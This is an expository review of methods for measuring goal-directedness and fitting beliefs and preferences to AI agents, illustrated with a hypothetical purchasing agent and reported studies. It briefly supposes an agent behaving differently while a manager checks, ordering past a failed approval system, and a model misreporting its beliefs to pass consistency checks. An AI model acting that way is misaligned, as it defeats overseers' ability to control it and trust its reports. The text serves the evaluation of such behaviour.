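Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition of frames, and a proof, to future work. They are right that the choices are unavoidable, but calling them "arbitrary", as they do, seems too strong. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, yet a police officer has a good reason to measure a car's speed relative to the road. An engineer who plans to replace the heater likewise has a good reason to put it outside the thermostat's boundary. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest that observers might choose frames for their power to predict or explain. A measurement of goal-directedness means little unless it is reported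 with the boundary, the variables and the candidate goals.

### Agent or device

Orseau and colleagues turn the choice between stances into a calculation. They call a system a device if a rule from inputs to outputs describes it best, and an agent if a goal does. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

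Each probability on the right is an average over many candidates. A broad set of possible rules spreads its probability over many behaviours, so it assigns little to each one. A goal that predicts the behaviour precisely can therefore be the better-supported explanation, even though some rule would also reproduce the behaviour.

The experimenters tested the method on a triangle that moved around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They chose the triangle's paths themselves. The device hypothesis covered every rule based on the triangle's last move and the contents of the cell ahead, over 100 trillion rules in all. The agent hypothesis covered only four goals, one for each balloon, and allowed for mistakes.

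| Path of the triangle | Result |
|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Almost certainly a device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | Almost certainly a device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | Agent, about 99.9% |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Almost certainly an agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device, 92% |

The random path shows that the method only compares two explanations, even when both are poor. On another path, the triangle went toward the magenta balloon and then turned to the green one. The method clearly favored the device hypothesis if agents had to keep one goal throughout, but favored the agent hypothesis just as clearly when Orseau and colleagues allowed occasional changes of goal. The triangle's path was the same in both cases, so the result depended on the observers' assumptions about agents. The intentional stance has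 the same weakness, but the calculation at least makes the assumptions visible.

### Would it act differently if its actions had different effects?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that this method is based only on what a system actually does. A rock may happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe and stop the water, but it would stay the same if the pipe were wider. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

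Their example is a mouse standing on ice between two squares. It moves in the direction it chooses 75% of the time and slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%

Suppose a mouse on ice must choose left or right to reach some cheese, which is on the right 90% of the time. Because the mouse sometimes slips the other way, it has a 70% chance of getting the cheese if it chooses right and a 30% chance if it chooses left. A mouse that wants cheese and a mouse that turns right out of habit will both choose right. If the experimenters move the cheese so that it is on the right only 10% of the time, the two chances swap. The first mouse should start choosing left once it has learned of the change, while the second will keep choosing right. The experimenters could instead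 make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually goes the wrong way, which would have the same effect.

Kenton and colleagues formalise this with a causal graph. It contains the mouse's choice, position and reward, and a "mechanism" for each. The mechanism of the choice is the mouse's decision rule, and the mechanism of the position is how the ice behaves. If changing the ice or the cheese changes the decision rule, the graph gets an arrow from the changed mechanism to the decision rule. An algorithm uses these arrows to work out which variables are decisions and which are the goals they serve. The test is fair only if the system can find out about the change, which the mouse does by learning from repeated trials.

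In an online introduction to the idea, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues describe a Mr Jones who runs a sprinkler because it makes the grass green. If someone replaced the lawn with grass that needs less water, he might water less, because the consequences of watering drive his behaviour.

The thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will turn the cooler on when the room is cold and make the room colder. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its designers counts as an agent. Similarly, most policies trained by reinforcement learning fail the test alone but count as agents together with their training process. A trained policy no longer changes, but retraining in a different environment would produce a different one.

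Kenton and colleagues consider this an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. It also makes the test much easier to pass. Even a hammer and its makers would seem to pass, because the makers would have designed the hammer differently for different nails. An engineer who wants to know how a finished product will perform after a change has to test it without its makers.

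Language-model agents are harder to classify. Suppose the documentation for a supplier's website changes to say that the "confirm" button now cancels an order. The purchasing agent will probably stop pressing it, although its model's weights are the same. Abel and colleagues would point out that whether the agent's policy has adapted depends on the frame. If the policy covers everything the agent might read, it has received a new input but hasn't changed. It has adapted if the documentation counts as the way the agent learns about a changed world. In either case, the experiment shows the engineer whether the agent's actions follow the goal when the means of reaching it change.

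### Scoring goal-directedness

The causal test gives only a yes-or-no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score called maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better a goal predicts a system's choices than random guessing does.

The calculation starts with a candidate goal, written as a utility function. It then needs a prediction of how a system with that goal would behave, and real systems make mistakes. So for each level of success, it assumes the most random behaviour that achieves that level. This avoids building in assumptions about anything except the goal and the system's competence. For a single decision, the predicted probability of choosing action a is

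π_β(a) = exp(β × U(a)) / Σ exp(β × U(b))

where the sum covers all available actions b, and β represents competence. When β is 0, the prediction is a random choice, and as β grows, the prediction concentrates on the best action. The score uses whichever β predicts the system best. In a fully observable environment, it is

MEG = max over β of E[Σ (ln π_β(action) − ln(1/n))]

where n is the number of available actions, the sum covers all the decisions, and the average E is over what the system really does.

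Suppose a purchasing agent chooses between a reliable supplier, with utility 1, and an unreliable one, with utility 0. It chooses the reliable one 90% of the time. The best prediction also gives that supplier a 90% chance, which requires β = ln 9, or about 2.2. The score is then

0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 − ln 0.5 = −0.325 + 0.693 = 0.368

The unit is the nat, a measure of information based on natural logarithms.

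| How often the agent chooses the better supplier | MEG in nats |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

An agent that always chooses the worse supplier is unlikely to be doing so by accident, which explains the odd-looking result in the last row. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could mark such cases.

Multiplying all the utilities by 10 leaves the score unchanged, and a system always scores zero for an outcome it can't affect. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions and options. A system making ten separate choices between two suppliers could score up to 6.9 nats, so scores from tasks of different sizes aren't directly comparable.

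MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a grid of 40 squares, where an agent had to reach a goal beside a cliff while wind sometimes pushed it toward the edge. As they made its policy more random, the score fell toward zero. They then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four in each direction along the edges. Perfect policies scored lower for this official goal, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. But the score stayed high when they searched for the utility function that best explained the behaviour, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and a narrower goal therefore predicted its path better.

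A search like this can also give strange answers. Imagine two thermostats in a room that is too cold half the time and too warm the other half. One works and the other is stuck on "heat". For each decision, they would score:

| | Goal: keep the room near 20° | Goal: make the room as hot as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Working thermostat | 0.69 | 0 |
| Stuck thermostat | 0 | 0.69 |

The measure separates the two thermostats well if the engineer has a goal in mind. If the engineer accepts whichever goal fits best, a broken switch looks as goal-directed as a working one. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is worse if the candidate goals can refer to a system's own actions, because any system that always acts the same way in the same situation then gets the maximum score. Measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes would therefore be uninformative.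 A low score is also inconclusive, because the researchers may not have thought of the real goal.

A MEG score also applies only to the conditions in which it was measured. In the simulated warehouse with on-screen warnings, the policy that fills the shelves and the one that clears the warnings would get identical scores for both goals. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like Kenton's might distinguish true goals from ones that merely fit the behaviour so far. They also warn that computing the score may be impractical in large environments.

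### Correcting for ability

A purchasing agent that often picks a bad supplier may be poor at comparing quotes, or it may be able to compare them and not bother. MEG gives it a low score in both cases. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by measuring how fully a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

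Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Random choices would give 15 cm on average, full use of the model's abilities would give 17 cm, and its towers average 16.5 cm. The model gains 1.5 cm over random choices out of a possible 2 cm, so its score is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. A clumsy model can still score 1 if it does as well as its limited abilities allow.

The researchers used four tasks in a simulated world with three to five blocks:

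- choosing the two tallest blocks for a tower, using measurements with a typical error of 10%;
- dividing blocks of known height into two towers as nearly equal as possible;
- building those two towers step by step, while 20% of actions go wrong and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes appear;
- building two equal towers without knowing the heights in advance.

To estimate how well a model would do if it fully used its abilities, the researchers tested each skill separately. For the task of building a tall tower, they asked the model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations in which a builder made errors of the same size and chose the two blocks that seemed tallest.

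The tests, run in March and April 2025, covered eight models, all now old. Most did not fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Every model measured each block fewer times when the measurements were part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking any more.

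The models' scores differed from their task performance. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built specified towers almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than other models when they also had to plan the towers, so they scored lower. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made mistakes on the larger task, but only about as many as expected from their separate skills, so they scored close to the maximum. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, but the results remained far below what its abilities allowed.

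The method assumes that a small task takes less motivation than a large one, and that the separate skills are all a model needs for the large one. The second assumption is questionable, because keeping several steps in order is also a skill. Everitt and colleagues reply that the logs show the models nearly always understood how to approach the task, and that the length of the text didn't explain the decline. But a model can know what to do and still lose track of it. A low score could also reflect a competing goal, since developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short. The score doesn't distinguish between these causes, and an engineer would respond differently to each.

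### Reading beliefs and plans inside a model

An agent can also go wrong because it is mistaken about its surroundings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore examined a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, navigate to a goal in grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 cells. The model received the whole grid as text and moved one step at a time. The researchers ran it ten times on each of 300 grids.

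The model chose the best available move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% of the time on the largest. Rotating a grid, reflecting it or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to a familiar layout.

A useless key was more of a problem. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. They suggest the model had learned from its training text that keys mean progress in games. If so, something other than the stated goal was influencing its choices.

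The researchers then trained a small network, called a probe, to identify what was in each cell from the model's activations, which are the numbers its layers produce while processing text. The probe was right for about 70% to 75% of the cells when it used activations from just before the model began its written reasoning. It did poorly on walls, but its estimates of the positions of the agent and the goal were less than two steps off on average.

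Arghal and colleagues used this decoded map to check whether the model's bad moves were consistent with its apparent beliefs about the grid. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. They conclude that inaccurate beliefs, rather than a lack of goal-directedness, explain a substantial share of the failures.

That is plausible, but the figure probably overstates it. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves often lead toward the goal, so an incorrect map will make some wrong moves look right by chance. Maps with random errors would give a useful baseline for how often this happens. The real grid also explained the model's moves better than the decoded map did (about 87% against 82.5%), so some of the map's errors must come from the probe rather than the model.

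A second probe predicted the next ten moves at once from the model's activations. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time using activations from before the written reasoning and 66.5% using activations from after it, compared with 25% by chance. It got all of the first five moves right in only 7.3% of cases using the earlier activations, but chance would give 0.1%. The model therefore seems to hold a rough plan at first and to focus on the next step as it reasons.

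It is less clear that the model uses the information the probes can read because, as with the world-model theorem, the presence of information doesn't prove that it guides the choice. The researchers replaced activations with ones from a grid where the agent or goal was in a different place. This changed the model's choices only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Changing a single layer at the points where the probes had read the map had no effect.

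### The case against measurement

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such method can measure goal-directedness objectively. One reason is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse running toward cheese might want that piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or cheese right now. Similarly, an agent that seems to want bearings in stock might want bearings from its usual supplier, or want them in stock only while the manager is checking.

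Experiments can rule out the alternatives that matter, but not every alternative, because an observer can always add another condition. For example, if the engineer worries that the agent favors its usual supplier regardless of the offer, presenting a better offer from a different supplier will help show whether it does.

Their example of two mice is harder because, if both want the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. A mouse that walks away from the cheese may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. The causal graph contains a loop, and the computation needed by known methods for solving such problems grows exponentially with the number of decisions. A purchasing agent that rejects a good price could likewise be incompetent or negotiating. Engineers could test it against a supplier that follows a fixed script, but the result might not hold with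 real suppliers, who respond to the agent's tactics.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that researchers can find goals inside a model. Different systems may represent the same goal in completely different ways, and part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse could reliably find cheese by looking only for something yellow.

One of the papers they criticise is Xu and Rivera's *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024). Xu and Rivera trained copies of a language model on maths problems, giving some copies feedback on every token of an answer and others on only one or ten. They treated sparse feedback as a stand-in for goal-directedness, since a policy that earns rare rewards has to look further ahead. A classifier learned to use the copies' activations to distinguish between them, and it still worked on models trained with different maths problems. This shows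 that the classifier could recognise a training method, but the link between that method and goal-directedness is an assumption.

Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple sorting tasks, and tried to tell from the networks' weights which task each had learned. Their probes did no better than chance. They infer that networks don't encode goals directly, but the evidence is weak because sorting points into two groups barely counts as pursuing a goal, and networks that do the same thing can have very different weights. Arghal and colleagues had more success with the activations of a single model.

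Rajcic and Søgaard would put agents in realistic simulations with other agents and watch what they do, instead of measuring their goals. They admit that such simulations will go out of date as people find new uses for agents. They also accept that measures of goal-directedness can be useful if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. That is close to the position of MacDermott and colleagues, who treat their score as evidence relative to a chosen set of variables.

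### Agency as something people attribute

Social scientists have a more basic objection. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, and increasingly to machines, in particular social situations, rather than a property inside a system. They cite a study in which only some of the people who talked with a chatbot regarded it as an agent. They also quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that agency "is not a quantity that can be measured".

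For Timaite and Castelle, agency involves accountability as well as flexible behaviour. Others can praise or blame an agent, and it has rights and duties that they recognise. Timaite and Castelle examined six influential definitions of agents from the 1990s and found an element of accountability in only one. They also see a motive for leaving it out. A company that persuades people its software is an agent may be able to shift blame for harm onto the software.

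The warning is reasonable, but it concerns whether the purchasing agent can owe anyone an explanation, which depends on people and institutions. A measure of goal-directedness is meant to help with predictions that don't depend on them, such as whether the agent will place an unapproved order tonight. Goal-directedness is also only one of the dimensions on which philosophers such as Dung assess agency, so a high score would not make the software responsible for anything. Timaite and Castelle have a stronger case against people who treat such a score as a measure of agency as a whole.

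Researchers can accept that an observer has to choose the frame for measuring goal-directedness, because the system's behaviour still determines the result. For example, an engineer might propose that the purchasing agent is trying to keep parts in stock at approved prices, not just to keep them in stock. If the approval system failed during a shortage, an agent with the first goal would wait, while an agent with the second would order anyway. The engineer can write down both predictions, switch off the approval system in a test environment and see what the agent does. If it orders, the proposed goal has failed to predict its behaviour.

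## Describing decisions as beliefs and preferences

An AI purchasing agent may have exactly the goal its manager intended and still make a decision the manager dislikes, perhaps because it assigns a low probability to a late delivery or gives little weight to avoiding one. Decision theory describes choices in terms of both beliefs, expressed as probabilities, and preferences, expressed as a utility function. Economists have long applied the theory to people, and researchers now use it to test language models.

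### Expected utility and its axioms

Suppose the bearings may arrive too late to keep the factory running. Express delivery costs $1,500 more and would certainly get them there in time, while a stoppage would cost $10,000. If p is the chance of a stoppage with ordinary delivery, express delivery pays when

p × 10,000 > 1,500, or p > 15%

A goal-directed controller makes the same kind of calculation when it multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds the results. Decision theorists call this total the action's expected utility, and their rule is to choose the action with the highest total. Utility is measured in money in this example, but it doesn't have to be. A company might sensibly pay for express delivery even if the chance of a stoppage were only 5%, because a $10,000 loss would bankrupt it.

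It isn't obvious that a sensible agent has to multiply probabilities by utilities at all. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that it must choose as if it did, provided its preferences among gambles satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it prefers supplier A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
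- Continuity: if it prefers delivery on time to delivery a week late, and a week late to a stoppage, then some gamble between delivery on time and a stoppage is exactly as good to it as delivery a week late.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C, whatever C is. The same holds for any other odds.

Continuity also gives a way to measure utility. We can assign on-time delivery a utility of 1 and a stoppage a utility of 0. If the agent is indifferent between a delivery a week late and a gamble with a 90% chance of on-time delivery and a 10% chance of a stoppage, the late delivery has a utility of 0.9. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, like the zero point and the size of a degree on a thermometer.

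People often seem to violate independence. In a case devised by the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Removing an 89% chance of $1 million from both options in the first pair gives the second pair, so under independence the preference should not change. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, points out that the choices don't show which axiom has failed. The philosopher Isaac Levi explained the same pattern by giving up completeness and keeping independence.

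*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested several families of language models on the four axioms. The models satisfied the axioms more often when they reasoned in writing before answering. Qwen3-4B, a small model, switched from a sure sum to a gamble almost exactly where the gamble's expected value became higher. But when a prompt told it to feel fear, it refused nearly every gamble. It also strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones, even when nothing suggested that the unknown odds were worse. So a utility function fitted to a model's choices under one prompt may not describe its choices under another.

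### One refusal, two explanations

Von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed that the agent knows the probabilities. A purchasing agent usually has to estimate them, so an observer who wants to explain its choices has to work out both its beliefs and its utilities.

Suppose two agents both refuse express delivery at $1,500. Agent A agrees with the manager that a stoppage would cost $10,000 but puts its chance at 10%. Agent B puts the chance at 20% but treats a stoppage as only a $5,000 loss. Each expects to lose $1,000 by refusing, which is less than the fee. Changing the fee doesn't distinguish them, because both will accept any fee below $1,000 and refuse any fee above it. Their choices reveal only the product of the probability and the cost of a stoppage.

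The difference determines how an engineer should correct each agent. If the true chance is 20%, agent A needs better information about deliveries. Agent B needs information about the cost of a stoppage, and more delivery data would not help it.

A different kind of choice can separate the two. Suppose someone offers each agent a ticket that pays $1,000 if production stops. Agent A should pay up to $100 for it and agent B up to $200, if money is worth the same to them whether or not production stops. One can also offer gambles whose odds everyone knows, so that only utilities can explain the choices.

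In practice, these methods may need a lot of data. Helzner examined how much a statistical model could recover from simulated choices. The model could estimate quite precisely how closely an agent's choices followed expected utility, but the agent's beliefs and utilities remained uncertain because a change in one could compensate for a change in the other. Adding gambles with known odds made the utilities recoverable in principle, but with a realistic number of choices, it reduced the uncertainty about them by less than 1%.

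Researchers can ask a language model to state a probability in one conversation and make a decision in another, so that giving the first answer doesn't influence the second. This shortcut is less reliable with people, and it only helps if the stated probability is the one that guides the model's decision.

### Does everything maximise some utility function?

A more basic objection, which also applies to measures of goal-directedness, is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. An observer can assign a utility of 1 to doing exactly what the agent did and 0 to doing anything else. If every possible agent maximises some utility function, learning that a particular agent does so doesn't help predict what it will do.

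The axioms don't prevent this, because an observer can always describe the outcomes more finely. An agent that chooses supplier A over B, B over C and C over A seems to violate transitivity. But the cycle disappears if the observer treats "buying from A when B was available" and "buying from A when C was available" as different outcomes.

The theory becomes testable again when the observer limits in advance what utility may depend on. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about medical diagnosis. If a model's utility can depend on everything in a patient's file, any pattern of diagnoses maximises some utility function, and the model needn't have any beliefs about the illness. The paper therefore lets utility depend only on the diagnosis and on whether the patient is ill. Anything else in the file can then affect the decision only by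 changing how likely the illness seems to the model.

The same limit makes claims about the purchasing agent testable. Suppose its utility may depend only on what it pays and whether production stops. If it pays for express delivery on Tuesdays but not on Wednesdays, at the same fee and estimated risk, either the description is wrong or the agent is choosing partly at random. The limit is a judgement and can be mistaken, since Wednesday deliveries might arrive when no one is there to unload them. But an engineer must add the day of the week to the utility function openly, and can then check whether the new version predicts next week's orders.

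A second safeguard is to test whether the utility function predicts choices that were not used to fit it. A function that rewards an agent for doing exactly what it did fits past behaviour perfectly but predicts nothing about new cases.

### Acting on one's own estimates

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested whether models' decisions fit their own estimates of success. They offered each model a series of nine contracts to write short programs. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if its program passed every test and lost $1 if it failed. Before deciding on each contract, the model had to state its chance of success, and it could see how its earlier contracts had turned out.

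The researchers drew the tasks from 271 that all the original models could solve and 193 that none could. They built one series for each of the 2⁹ = 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so exactly half the contracts were worth accepting. Accepting or refusing every contract would earn nothing on average.

All the models were overconfident, even after repeated failures. But they mostly accepted contracts when their stated chance of success was above a cut-off and declined the rest. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half the contracts and made a growing profit, while GPT-4.1 didn't change its behavior and roughly broke even. Sonnet had become more selective, but no better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones.

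From each cut-off, Barkan and colleagues worked out a utility function. At the cut-off p, a model with wealth w should be indifferent between accepting and declining:

p × U(w + 1) + (1 − p) × U(w − 1) = U(w)

Suppose a model that has so far earned nothing accepts contracts only when it estimates its chance of success at above 70%. With U(0) = 0 and U(1) = 1, the equation gives U(−1) = −0.7 / 0.3, or about −2.3, so losing a dollar is more than twice as bad for the model as gaining one is good. All the models appeared risk-averse in this sense. Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their estimates, and that flaws in those estimates caused the poor results.

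The cut-offs are good evidence that stated confidence and decisions are related, but the rest of the conclusion is less well supported. The models gave their estimate and their decision in a single reply, so they may have chosen a decision to match the number they had just given. The researchers also credit the models with fitted utility functions that all rise with wealth, but the equation guarantees this for any cut-off between 0% and 100%.

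The aversion to risk has at least two other explanations. The models had instructions to decline any contract they weren't confident about, which would raise an obedient model's cut-off even if it didn't dislike losses. Or a model might report a 70% chance of success while acting as if the chance were 50%. As with agents A and B, a cautious preference and a lower private estimate lead to the same refusals.

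### Whether stated beliefs match actions

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, published in February 2026, provides a stricter test because it collected beliefs and decisions in separate conversations. Yamin and colleagues gave four models descriptions of patients who might have heart disease, diabetes, or one of the causes of fever or crying in young children. Each model estimated the probability of the condition in one conversation, and in another it diagnosed the patient as ill or healthy, or deferred the decision.

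Yamin and colleagues checked whether a model's stated probability includes everything its decision reveals about the patient. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses only the first group as ill. If the first group actually has more heart disease, the model's decisions contain information that its stated probabilities leave out. They also checked whether the decisions move in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. Neither check requires an assumption about how much weight the model gives to a missed diagnosis.

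All 16 combinations of model and condition failed the first check, but often by a small margin. When the researchers used the stated probability to predict who was ill, adding the model's decision reduced the error by about 5% on average for GPT-5 with high reasoning and for DeepSeek-R1, and by about 15% for Llama 4 Scout. On the second check, nine combinations clearly passed, six were inconclusive and one clearly failed.

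So the stronger models' stated probabilities were a fair but incomplete guide to what they did. Passing both checks wouldn't prove that a model holds the beliefs it states because, as Yamin and colleagues acknowledge, a capable enough model could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

### What fitted preferences add to the study of alignment

In May 2026 the same group turned from beliefs to preferences. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, used the same models and conditions to estimate how bad each model considered a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferred decision. The idea is easiest to see without deferral. If a model starts diagnosing illness when the probability reaches 20%, then at that point

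0.8 × cost of a false alarm = 0.2 × cost of a missed illness

so it treats a missed illness as four times as bad. Real models aren't perfectly consistent, so the researchers assumed that a model usually picks the option with the lowest expected cost but sometimes picks another, and found the costs that made its decisions most likely.

They also asked the models what costs they were using. The table shows how often each set of costs matched the models' decisions.

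| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs when the prompt supplied the true probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 90% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 99% |

The models therefore described their own priorities poorly, and asking about a specific patient instead of the task in general helped little. Some of the gap was to be expected, because the researchers chose the fitted costs to match these same decisions. In some conditions the models also deferred almost every time. A very low cost of deferral fits that behaviour but reveals little about how the models weigh the two kinds of error.

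The method is attractive for alignment mainly because it separates mistaken beliefs from misplaced priorities. A hospital whose model misses too many illnesses would want to know whether the model underestimates the risk or gives too much weight to avoiding false alarms. Yamin and colleagues tested whether this diagnosis could predict the effect of a correction. When they instructed models to use particular costs, the fitted costs usually moved in the right direction but often stopped short of the target or overshot it. GPT-5's fitted costs moved the wrong way in 12.5% of cases with high reasoning and 25% with minimal reasoning. The predicted and actual improvements had a correlation of 0.56, so the method's predictions were useful but far from exact.

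Correcting the models' beliefs worked less predictably. Giving them the true probabilities should have improved decisions most where their own estimates were worst, but the correlation between predicted and actual benefit was slightly negative (−0.26). The theory treats beliefs and preferences as separate, but the probabilities also changed the models' apparent preferences, making them less willing to defer. Similarly, giving the purchasing agent a better estimate of the risk of a stoppage might change its apparent preferences about stoppages.

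### Preferences that don't motivate

A utility function can predict a model's choices very well but be of little use for predicting what the model will work for. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first had seven models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a number of people from one country or another, or adopting one of two policies. They fitted a utility function to each model's choices in each of four subject areas. These functions correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices not used in the fitting, and never less than 88.9%, so by that standard the models had real and orderly preferences.

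Zhou and Ackerman then had the models write grant abstracts, essays and reports on technical failures, and translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's work won. One version used an outcome the model ranked high, and the other used one it ranked low. Three other models judged which piece was better without knowing what the sponsor had promised.

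| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high, or one it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal to make an effort, or none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator, or merely "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Sponsor funds something harmful, or no sponsor | 40.5% |

The favoured outcomes made no detectable difference to essay quality, even when the gap in utility was wider or the models could reason before writing. The models were capable of better essays, since they wrote them when the prompt included an appeal for effort.

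The experiment doesn't rule out the possibility that the models didn't believe in the sponsor. They did respond to harmful sponsors, so they weren't ignoring that part of the prompt, but developers train models not to help with harm, and that training could lower the quality of the work whether or not a model believes the promise. The experiment does show that a ranking obtained by asking about hypothetical outcomes may not carry over to another kind of task. Zhou and Ackerman infer that an alarming ranking, such as one that values some nationalities above others, isn't necessarily a safety concern. That seems right about effort on writing tasks, but the same ranking could matter a great deal if someone let the model decide whom to help. The researchers did not test the most capable models of the time.

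### Newcomb's problem

Expected utility depends on the probability of each outcome given an action. Usually an action changes the probability of an outcome by helping to cause it. But an action can also be evidence about something it doesn't cause, and decision theorists disagree about whether expected utility should take that evidence into account.

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You can take only the opaque box or both boxes. A very accurate predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that one, and has left it empty if it expected you to take both. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) follows Nozick in presenting the puzzle as two seemingly valid arguments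 with opposite conclusions.

In evidential decision theory, your choice counts as evidence about the prediction. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. Taking one box is therefore the better choice under this theory, as it is with any predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time.

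Causal decision theory counts only what your choice can bring about. Your choice can't change whether the money is already in the opaque box, and taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more either way, so according to the theory you should take both. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) treats these two arguments as central to the problem and rejects the view that such a situation could never arise.

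A company's suppliers may be able to predict what its AI purchasing agent will do, either by running the same agent themselves or by studying thousands of its past orders. Suppose suppliers charge more to buyers known to accept late price rises. On any single order, accepting a small rise may be cheaper than looking for another supplier, but an agent known to refuse would get better prices from the start.

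### What reinforcement learners do

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when a learning agent faces a predictor like this. The agents learn an average reward for each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest average. In this version of the problem, the predictor knows the agent's policy, which is its probability of taking only the opaque box, but not which action it will take each time. The opaque box contains 10 points with that probability, and the transparent box always contains 5.

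| Chance that the agent takes one box | Average reward when it takes one | Average reward when it takes both | Average reward overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

In every row, taking both boxes earns 5 points more than taking one. The agent therefore learns to take both boxes more often, which makes the predictor fill the opaque box less often. If the agent's policy settles, it settles on always taking both boxes and earns 5 points, whereas always taking one would have earned 10.

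Bell and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If such an agent occasionally tries every action and its policy settles, the final policy must be "ratifiable", meaning that every action the agent takes is the best available, given that it follows that policy. Always taking one box isn't ratifiable, because an agent with that policy would do better on any given occasion by taking both. An agent that stops exploring too early can keep taking one box, but only because it never learns what taking both would earn.

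Some agents never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, Death predicts whether you will stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and waits for you in the city he thinks you will choose. The best policy is to choose at random with equal odds. A common kind of learner can't adopt that policy because it nearly always takes whichever action currently looks best. Once it favours one city, Death goes there and the other starts to look better. Bell and colleagues also constructed a problem with three actions in which even an agent that can mix its actions evenly keeps moving away from the only ratifiable policy.

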